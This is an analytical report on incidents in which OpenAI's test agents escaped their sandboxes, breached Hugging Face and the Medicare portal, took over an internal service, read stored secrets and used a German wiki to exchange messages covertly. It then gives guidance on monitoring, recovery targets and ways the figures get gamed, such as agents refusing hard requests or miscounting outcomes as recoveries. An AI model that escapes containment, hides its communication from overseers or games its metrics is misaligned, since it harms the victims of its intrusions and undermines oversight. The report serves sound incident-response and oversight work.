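OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 that gives the times of many events to the minute. The table adds dates from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the Italian site noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report.

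| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs reach the internet by an unapproved route, and an internal team notices some disallowed access around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
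| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's production systems first disclose internal data to an agent |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last agent action at Hugging Face, after its security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
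| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as missed warnings. On 27 June, however, the monitoring worked, and the people who investigated found real agent activity but let it continue. On 5 July, responders fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating with one another. Both failures came after detection, in the diagnosis and action stages of the time budget.

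Hugging Face contained the intrusion into its own systems six days before OpenAI alerted it on 20 July. OpenAI identified the source of the attack and told the company about stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI's own containment is harder to date because it happened in stages. Its responders began stopping the tests on 19 July and fully blocked new ones by 20 July. On 23 July, the company reported that it had shut down all work with the model family involved. It then found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July. An operator that records a single containment time should state which of these events the time refers to.

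### The Medicare timeline

Much of the second timeline comes from documents released to the Australian parliament in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). The other times below are also Australian.

| Time (AEST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent retrieves non-public data from the Medicare portal |
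| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin validating the report, with repairs also under way |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
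| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. The email stayed there for 35 and a half hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in person on 1 September but did not raise the breach, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

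At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said the company had since learned that it is better to tell them what it knows, even if that is incomplete.

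The Hugging Face case supports that lesson because early contact helped establish the facts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face while it was still investigating, and the two companies discovered that they had found the same credentials. A premature warning can be wrong, but Services Australia could have started checking its portal in August with little more than a date and a description of the suspicious requests.

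### How much of the delay came before detection

The intervals below use 04:38 UTC on 11 July as the start of the Hugging Face intrusion. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's own timeline starts with an action on 9 July. Using that date would add about two days to each interval measured from the start of the intrusion.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event to OpenAI's detection | 8 days 7 hours | 43 to 54 days |
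| Event to containment | 2 days 10 hours at Hugging Face; 8 days 13 hours until OpenAI began stopping the tests | Unknown |
| Event to notice of the affected party | About 9 to 10 days | 83 days |
| Detection to notice | 12 to 36 hours | 29 to 40 days |
| Share of the delay to notice that came before detection | 85% to 94% | 52% to 65% |

Some of these are ranges because the sources give a date without an hour. For Medicare, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and the parliamentary documents show that it knew by 12 August. The earliest it could have learned of the breach is therefore 1 August.

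The time taken to contain the Medicare intrusion is unknown. OpenAI said it found no evidence of ongoing access, but that doesn't establish when the agent stopped. Services Australia was still working to repair the vulnerability on 14 September, 87 days after the intrusion, and another attacker might have used it in the meantime.

An escalation clock that started at detection would miss most of the delay in both incidents. It would record 12 to 36 hours for the Hugging Face notice and leave out more than eight days. For the Medicare incident, it would record at least 29 days and leave out more than half the delay.

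An operator that is slow to detect its agents' failures can't count on the affected organisation to notice them. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself within two and a half days, but in the Medicare case, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. He argued that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which would help against any attacker.

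Finding old failures is also expensive. OpenAI said in late September or early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 dedicated processors. The review goes back to November 2025. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

### Legal reporting deadlines

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities. The table summarises their main terms as first enacted. Later amendments may have changed the details, so a company should check the current texts.

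| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who must be told | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | From 2 August 2026 at the earliest |
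| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour deadline, an appropriate authority such as the police | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer learns of a safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | From 1 January 2027 |

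Article 73 probably would not have covered either incident, even if it had already applied. It covers high-risk systems on the EU market, such as software that screens job applicants, and a model in an internal research test is not one. The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, for example a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

California's law was in force during both intrusions, but most of its reporting categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator could argue that the Hugging Face agents fit this category because they evaded OpenAI's controls, but whether they used deception and whether catastrophic risk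 rose enough would be open to dispute. The Medicare breach fits the category much less well.

New York's law was not yet in force. It would cover a similar event in 2027 only if the event met the law's definition of an incident.

Even if all three laws had applied, they would not have shortened the time before detection. OpenAI identified its role in the Hugging Face intrusion within 36 hours of its alert, so it could have met even New York's 72-hour deadline while reporting an intrusion that was nine days old. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour limit would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day limit by 27 August, two weeks before the email.

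The three laws also direct reports to public authorities, although the organisation whose system was compromised needs the information most. A company could report to California on time without telling Services Australia. Other laws or contracts may require notice to the victim, but an operator should set its own deadlines rather than rely on the ones in these AI laws.

Voluntary rules can also have reporting categories that miss some incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it to exchange messages. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company had kept quiet about this for weeks. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure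 framework within weeks*, the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome such a rule.

### What OpenAI changed

In its August report, OpenAI announced tighter limits outside the model, including stricter network isolation and stronger sandboxes. The company is also developing tools to halt every test of a given type at once. These would have helped in July, when its responders were still finding affected models ten days after the alert.

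OpenAI's most specific new targets are for monitoring the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

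These rules address the mistake of 27 June. On-call staff had traced the alert to real agent activity, so they could not have dismissed it as a false alarm, and the new rule would have called for a pause.

The targets would also have made a difference on 19 July. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems, which the report lists at 14:43. If OpenAI had met both 30-minute targets, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03.

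But both targets count time only from when a monitor flags something, so they don't limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate knowing what the agents had done, and it doesn't show how the monitors would handle a new kind of failure. An operator could measure detection time by injecting failures at known times and recording how long the monitors take to find them.

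After the Medicare breach, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. Nobody can test a commitment to act "immediately" without a specific time limit and a defined starting point. The operator also needs to confirm that a person has received the notice, since nobody will act on an unread email in a public inbox.

OpenAI stresses that the agents in the Hugging Face incident lacked its production safeguards. In its preliminary experiments, adding the harness and instructions from its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline. This is a reasonable argument that customers' agents are less likely to cause such a breach, but it has little bearing on response times, because staff can prolong a failure in any kind of system by dismissing a real alert.

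OpenAI's August plan lists many controls without arguing that together they are sufficient. A safety case would have to make that argument for a specific context, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For tests like these, it could include the claims that agents can't reach the internet by an unapproved route and that staff will stop them within an hour if they do. Each claim would need evidence, such as results from escape tests and timed shutdown drills. The access on 26 May would have disproved the first claim six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. That could have stopped the tests if somebody had the duty to withdraw approval for them.

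### Limits on outside scrutiny

The reported time intervals for events inside OpenAI come largely from the company's own account. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They also state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they note.

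However, OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This period includes the intrusion but not the missed alerts of 27 June and 5 July or the response on 19 and 20 July. The review therefore can't confirm how long OpenAI took to detect the failure, stop its agents or notify Hugging Face. Hugging Face's records provide an independent check on the intrusion itself.

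METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower early investigations could establish the basic facts.

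American politicians have criticised both the failure and OpenAI's disclosure of it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) called the incident an unprecedented failure of safeguards and containment in a September letter. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had answered a request for its logs by pointing to its published reports and presentations. Publishing the complete logs could expose stolen credentials or ways to repeat the attack, but OpenAI could give the alert and response records privately to an outside investigator.

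ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. In September, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents, in which its systems act in ways people did not intend. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how to share these incidents.

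## Turning the three measures into targets an operator can test

OpenAI's 30-minute limits for handling alerts are unusually specific. Amazon and Google have published detailed guidance on agents and recovery, but neither gives numbers for the share of failures an agent should recover from, the deadline for human help or the limit on damage. The operator has to choose those numbers and then record enough failures to tell whether the agent meets them.

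### What Amazon's guidance specifies

*AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, from Amazon Web Services, gives example settings for automatic cutoffs, which stop an agent from calling a service that keeps failing. A cutoff could trigger at 50% errors within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row, with a test call every 30 seconds to see whether the service has recovered. The document also recommends quarterly fault-injection exercises outside the production environment.

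AWS says the right thresholds depend on the service. Suppose a refund agent handles 15 requests an hour and calls the payment provider about once every four minutes. A 60-second window would rarely contain more than one call, so a single error would usually produce a 100% error rate. A cutoff after five timeouts may also come too late. If the provider issues each refund but the confirmation is lost, the customer could receive five refunds before the cutoff. Neither threshold would detect a refund to the wrong customer, because that call succeeds.

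When a tool stays unavailable, AWS recommends trying an equivalent tool, then offering a reduced service, then calling a person. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* adds that the software should classify each failure first, so it retries only temporary errors and sends people only the failures it can't repair.

AWS tells operators to define a recovery time objective for each failure scenario but suggests no values. It lists the lack of such objectives as a common mistake, yet the maturity scale in its *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* doesn't include them until level 4 of 5. A company can reach level 3 with cutoffs, fallbacks and recovery workflows for every outside service without deciding how fast any of them must work. Choosing the time limits first would make more sense, because they determine whether a slow repair method is acceptable.

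### What Google's guidance specifies

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, presents guidance from Google's site reliability engineering (SRE) teams, which keep its services running. It describes three principles for agents that repair production systems. The first is transparency, which means an agent logs its evidence, the explanations it considered and its confidence. The second is real-time risk evaluation. Software assesses each proposed action under current conditions, since diverting traffic from one group of servers may be safe on an ordinary day and dangerous during a regional peak.

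The third principle is progressive authorisation. Google has five levels of autonomy, from 0 to 4. At level 2, an agent can carry out a repair only after a person approves it. At level 3, it acts alone in specific, bounded situations. Google's repair agent, AI Operator, works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. If the risk rises, separate control software moves a level 3 request down to level 2, which requires a person's approval. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent action in progress.

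Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that software has about two minutes to add background information to an alert. They also report that AI suggestions about the likely cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, and that automatically generated dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. These percentages measure how much faster people work with AI's help, but an operator can't turn them into a target without the underlying times in minutes.

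Google omits the more important numbers. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Google gives no success rate for it. An agent advances to level 3 after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on cases that people have checked, but Google states neither the rate nor the number of cases. Malesevic and Heiser call for high reliability objectives and well-defined backup options in their companion post, also titled *AI in SRE*, but give no values.

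### Tying autonomy to the error budget

An operator that adopts progressive authorisation needs a rule for when an agent gains or loses independence. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes using the error budget, extended from a service's availability to an agent's decisions. Policy breaches, invented actions, actions outside the agent's scope and cost overruns use up the budget, along with ordinary failures. The operator can let the agent do more alone while plenty of the budget remains, and sends more decisions to people as it shrinks.

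Telukunta and colleagues don't say how much autonomy should change at each point, and they haven't tested the rule. In their empirical work, they classified 62 public incidents, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments, which gives evidence about the state of the industry but not about whether this mechanism works.

The rule also has a serious weakness, because failures that nobody notices don't use up the budget. An operator with poor monitoring would see plenty of budget left and give its agent more freedom. Correcting this requires audits. Like any single ratio, the budget also gives every miss the same weight, so severe failures need separate limits.

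### A reliability profile for each service

*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, Nokia Bell Labs, 2026) addresses part of the detection problem by proposing that each service have a reliability profile that lists what its operator must check, record, recover and audit. Monitoring software then looks for missing records as well as error messages.

For a refund agent, the profile could require five records for every refund: the customer's request, the policy check, the approved amount, the idempotency key and the payment provider's confirmation. A refund without a confirmation would trigger an alert even if the agent had reported success. A refund with all five records could still be wrong, for example if the agent misread the policy, so this method finds only some unnoticed failures.

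Erman and colleagues also propose that an agent should operate without restrictions only if it has a valid profile for its outside actions and its reduced-service modes. Companies could start by checking that every accepted request has a plan, a record of any outside action and a final outcome. The researchers have not tested the design, but they list results that would refute it, such as monitoring software finding no problems that ordinary monitoring would miss.

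The monitoring software records more detail when risk rises and less when it falls. It uses different thresholds for the two changes and stays in each mode for a minimum time. The same approach would also help with error budgets. Without a gap between the thresholds, an agent whose budget hovers around one threshold could gain and lose the same permission every few days.

### Whether standards bodies have set targets

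As of late November 2026, no standards body seems to have published numerical recovery or escalation targets for agents. Several bodies published guidance in October, but the available accounts of it mention no such targets.

On 16 October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include verifying containment before restarting an agent, for example by replaying the incident to check whether the new controls would have caught it. The practices could also apply to companies that deploy agents, and the article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That article and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describe the same five phases,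 from preparation to reporting.

This guidance defines a control incident too narrowly for an operator's failure count. The definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and it treats an action as instructed if an attacker's hidden text prompted it. If a customer tricked a refund agent into paying twice, the shop would therefore lose money without a control incident being counted.

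Two days earlier, Singapore's media and technology regulator released a starter kit for testing agents. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* describes its four steps: identify risks, design realistic tests, analyse logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* adds that testers check whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

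The Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for the financial sector, published its final AI guidance on 15 October. The Board asks firms to set their own clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

NIST followed on 27 October with ten principles for agent identity and authorisation, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST also runs an initiative to encourage industry-led technical standards for agents, so more may come. But Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that governments, standards bodies and evaluators have not settled how to divide the work.

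### A sample standard for a refund agent

The standard below is an illustration with invented values. It assumes an online shop whose agent handles about 10,000 refund requests every four weeks.

| Term | Illustrative target |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The agent changes only the account and orders of the customer who wrote in; the payment system rejects any refund above $50 |
| Overall result | At least 99.5% of tasks end correctly, inside the boundary and within the time limits |
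| Failure rate before repair | At most 5% of tasks |
| Automatic recovery share | At least 90% of all failures, including those an audit finds, each within 5 minutes |
| High severity: money or personal data reaches the wrong person | A person resolves the failure within 1 hour of its start |
| Medium severity: wrong amount or duplicate refund | Within 8 hours |
| Low severity: late or confusing reply | Within 2 days |
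| Share that people resolve in time | At least 90% at each severity |
| Damage limit | At most $1,000 in refunds in any 60 minutes; no repair changes another customer's records |
| Review period | Four weeks, and after any change to the model or harness |
| Misses use half the error budget | The agent needs approval for refunds above $20 until it completes a full period within budget |
| Misses use the whole budget, or one failure crosses the boundary | A person approves every refund until the operator has fixed the cause and replayed the failure |

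The error budget is (1 − 0.995) × 10,000, or 50 tasks. If the agent only just meets the other targets, it fails on 500 tasks, repairs 450 and leaves 50 to people, who resolve 45 in time. The five late cases use a tenth of the budget. The rest would cover, for example, an outage that sends people 45 more cases than they can resolve in time.

The failure rate needs its own limit because without one the agent could fail half its tasks and still meet the overall target (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005). Thousands of customers would experience a failure and a repair, and each repair could do more damage, as the collateral damage in the GuardedAct tests showed.

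A high-severity failure counts against the budget even if a person resolves it within the hour, because the money or data has already left the boundary. The time limit still matters because the hourly cap keeps the loss from a malfunctioning agent to at most $1,000 if staff stop it within the hour.

The operator also has to limit what the agent may try within its five minutes. Suresh Babu and Agrawal divide their recovery budget into separate counters, including ones for retries, new plans, substitute tools and switches to another model. An operator could set a refund agent's retry limit to zero for any payment request without an idempotency key, which would prevent the duplicates that UndoBench found.

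### How many failures a target needs

Suppose the operator wants to show that the agent recovers from at least 99% of its failures. If the true share is exactly 99%, the chance of recovering from *n* failures in a row is 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The operator therefore needs 299 independent failures, and the agent has to recover from every one. If it fails on 5% of its tasks, this takes 5,980 tasks.

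| Recovery share to support | Failures needed if the agent recovers from all | Tasks at a 5% failure rate | Failures needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 580 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 1,180 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 5,980 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 4,742 |

An agent that meets the target can easily fail this test. With a true recovery share of 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of recovering from 299 failures in a row (0.995²⁹⁹). The operator should plan for a larger sample and decide its size in advance. Otherwise, the operator could restart the count after every miss and eventually get 299 recoveries in a row from a worse agent.

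The sample standard requires only 90%, which is much easier to support. With 500 failures in a period, the agent would have to recover from about 462 to support the target at 95% confidence. Recovering from exactly 90% wouldn't be enough, because an agent with a lower true recovery rate could reach that by chance.

Evidence about how people respond accumulates more slowly, because only about 50 cases reach them in four weeks and perhaps one of those is high-severity. At that rate, collecting 29 high-severity cases would take more than two years. The operator needs drills because it can't wait that long to find out whether anyone answers at night.

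### Model updates and correlated failures

A model update can invalidate the evidence, because a recovery share applies to one combination of model and harness. At 10,000 tasks every four weeks, collecting 299 failures takes about 17 days. If the provider updates the model every month, the operator lacks enough evidence about the current version for more than half of each month.

Many companies first send a small part of their traffic to a new version, which limits the damage if it is worse but also slows the test. With 10% of the traffic, the agent would have about 50 failures in four weeks. Even if it recovered from all of them, the operator could claim a recovery rate of only 94%. The operator can also replay saved failures on the new version within hours. This shows whether the update broke old repairs, but it doesn't reveal any mistakes that only the new model makes.

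The calculation also assumes that each failure is a separate test. Suppose 300 failures came from ten outages at the same payment provider, 30 from each, and the agent's repair worked for either all or none of the failures in each outage. The operator would have only ten separate tests, and even if all ten succeeded, they would support a recovery share of only 74%.

Running more agents doesn't necessarily help. Telukunta and colleagues warn that agents with the same underlying model can share its weaknesses and fail together. They recommend using different models for critical work. An operator should also group failures by cause and report the number of causes alongside the number of failures.

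### Using fault injection to supply cases

Fault injection can produce 299 failures in an afternoon. It is especially useful for rare failures, such as a refund that goes through just before the connection drops. Telukunta and colleagues suggest shutting agents down mid-task and feeding them false tool responses. AWS warns that recovery methods that work separately can fail together, so some tests should break two things at once.

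However, as with UndoBench, the result depends on the mix of faults. Suppose 80% of an agent's real failures are timeouts and 20% are misread instructions. It recovers from 99% of the timeouts and 60% of the misreadings. A test that injects only timeouts would report 99%, but the share in real work is:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912, or 91.2%

The operator should test each type of failure separately and weight the results by how often each type occurs in its own logs. Misread instructions are harder to inject than timeouts because testers can't trigger them on demand. Replaying real requests that the agent once misread is probably the best substitute.

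Tests outside the production environment also won't show whether people respond to alerts. To find out, the operator has to send a realistic alert to the staff on duty at an inconvenient hour and time each stage until somebody resolves it. Telukunta and colleagues recommend holding quarterly drills in which staff override or shut down agents, and recording the times.

### Finding the failures nobody noticed

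If the system repairs 90 of 100 detected failures, its recovery share appears to be 90%. If an audit then finds 50 more that nobody had noticed or repaired, the true share is 90 out of 150, or 60%.

A small audit can miss many failures even when it finds no mistakes. In the sample standard's four-week period, about 9,500 tasks end without a detected failure. If the operator checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 1%, at 95% confidence. That would mean 94 hidden failures, nearly twice the error budget. If 450 of the 500 detected failures were repaired, the recovery share could be as low as 450 out of 594, or 76%.

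To show that there are probably no more than 45 hidden failures, the operator would have to check about 630 tasks and find no mistakes. (The other five failures allowed in the budget are for the expected late cases.) At three minutes per task, the audit takes about 32 hours every four weeks. Any estimate of what the agent saves should account for this substantial amount of time.

Software can reduce the work by comparing every refund with the order and the customer's payment details. This would catch duplicates and wrong recipients, so people could concentrate on mistakes that require judgement, such as a misapplied policy.

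Telukunta and colleagues looked at 35 public deployments and found no controls on how the agents interact. From this they calculated that fewer than 8.6% of companies have such controls. But they had counted any control that a company didn't disclose as absent, so 8.6% is an upper bound only on the share of companies that publicly describe these controls, and more may have them. An auditor who reads only an agent's closing messages would make a similar mistake by assuming that anything the messages omit didn't happen.

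Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a similar problem at Google, where automatically generated labels can misstate how often an agent is right. Google has people review a varied sample of incidents and uses their answers to correct the labels. An operator could do the same with a language model that checks refunds, if people regularly review a random sample of its work.

### How people can game the targets

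The easiest way to improve the figures is to discourage escalation. Suppose a system repairs 80 of 100 failures and passes the other 20 to people, for a recovery share of 80%. To reduce escalations, a manager then has the agent instructed to involve staff only as a last resort. Of the next 100 failures, ten go unrecorded because the customers give up without reaching anybody. The recovery share rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, although the agent repairs no more failures than before.

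The operator can counter this by never rewarding a low number of escalations and by auditing more of the conversations in which a customer asked for a person. If the agent should have escalated a case and didn't, it should count as a missed time limit. Telukunta and colleagues' framework carries a similar risk because it treats manual oversight as unwanted labour and sets targets for reducing it, which staff could meet by overseeing less.

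Counting a worse result as a recovery also inflates the recovery rate. If the refund tool is down, the agent could offer store credit, and the log would show a completed task. AWS warns against lowering quality without telling users, and companies at level 4 of its second maturity scale compare recovered results with the normal standard. Store credit should count as a recovery only if the customer accepted it or the policy allowed it.

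The log can also list a repair as the agent's when staff made it. This is hard to detect if people and agents use the same account. Under NIST's October principles, each agent has an identity separate from those of the people it works for, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. The principles are meant for security, but they would also let an auditor see who made each repair.

Average recovery times can also mislead if the operator leaves out unresolved failures. When a workflow finishes with missing steps, Bholani treats its recovery time as effectively infinite. The operator could apply the same rule here by counting every unresolved failure as a missed time limit.

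| Practice | Effect on the figures | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the clock when staff open a ticket | Hides the time before detection | Take the start time from the system's logs |
| Giving a severe failure a lower severity | Allows hours more to resolve it | Set severity by fixed rules, such as who received the money |
| Closing a case early and opening a new one | Turns one late case into two punctual ones | Keep the original start time if the problem returns |
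| Having the agent refuse difficult requests | Removes likely failures from the count | Count every request, and audit refusals |
| Widening the boundary after an incident | Turns a breach into a contained failure | Judge each run by the boundary in force when it started |

These countermeasures work better if whoever reports the figures doesn't benefit from them. The team that runs the agent can collect the logs, but somebody else should choose the audit sample and decide the disputed cases.
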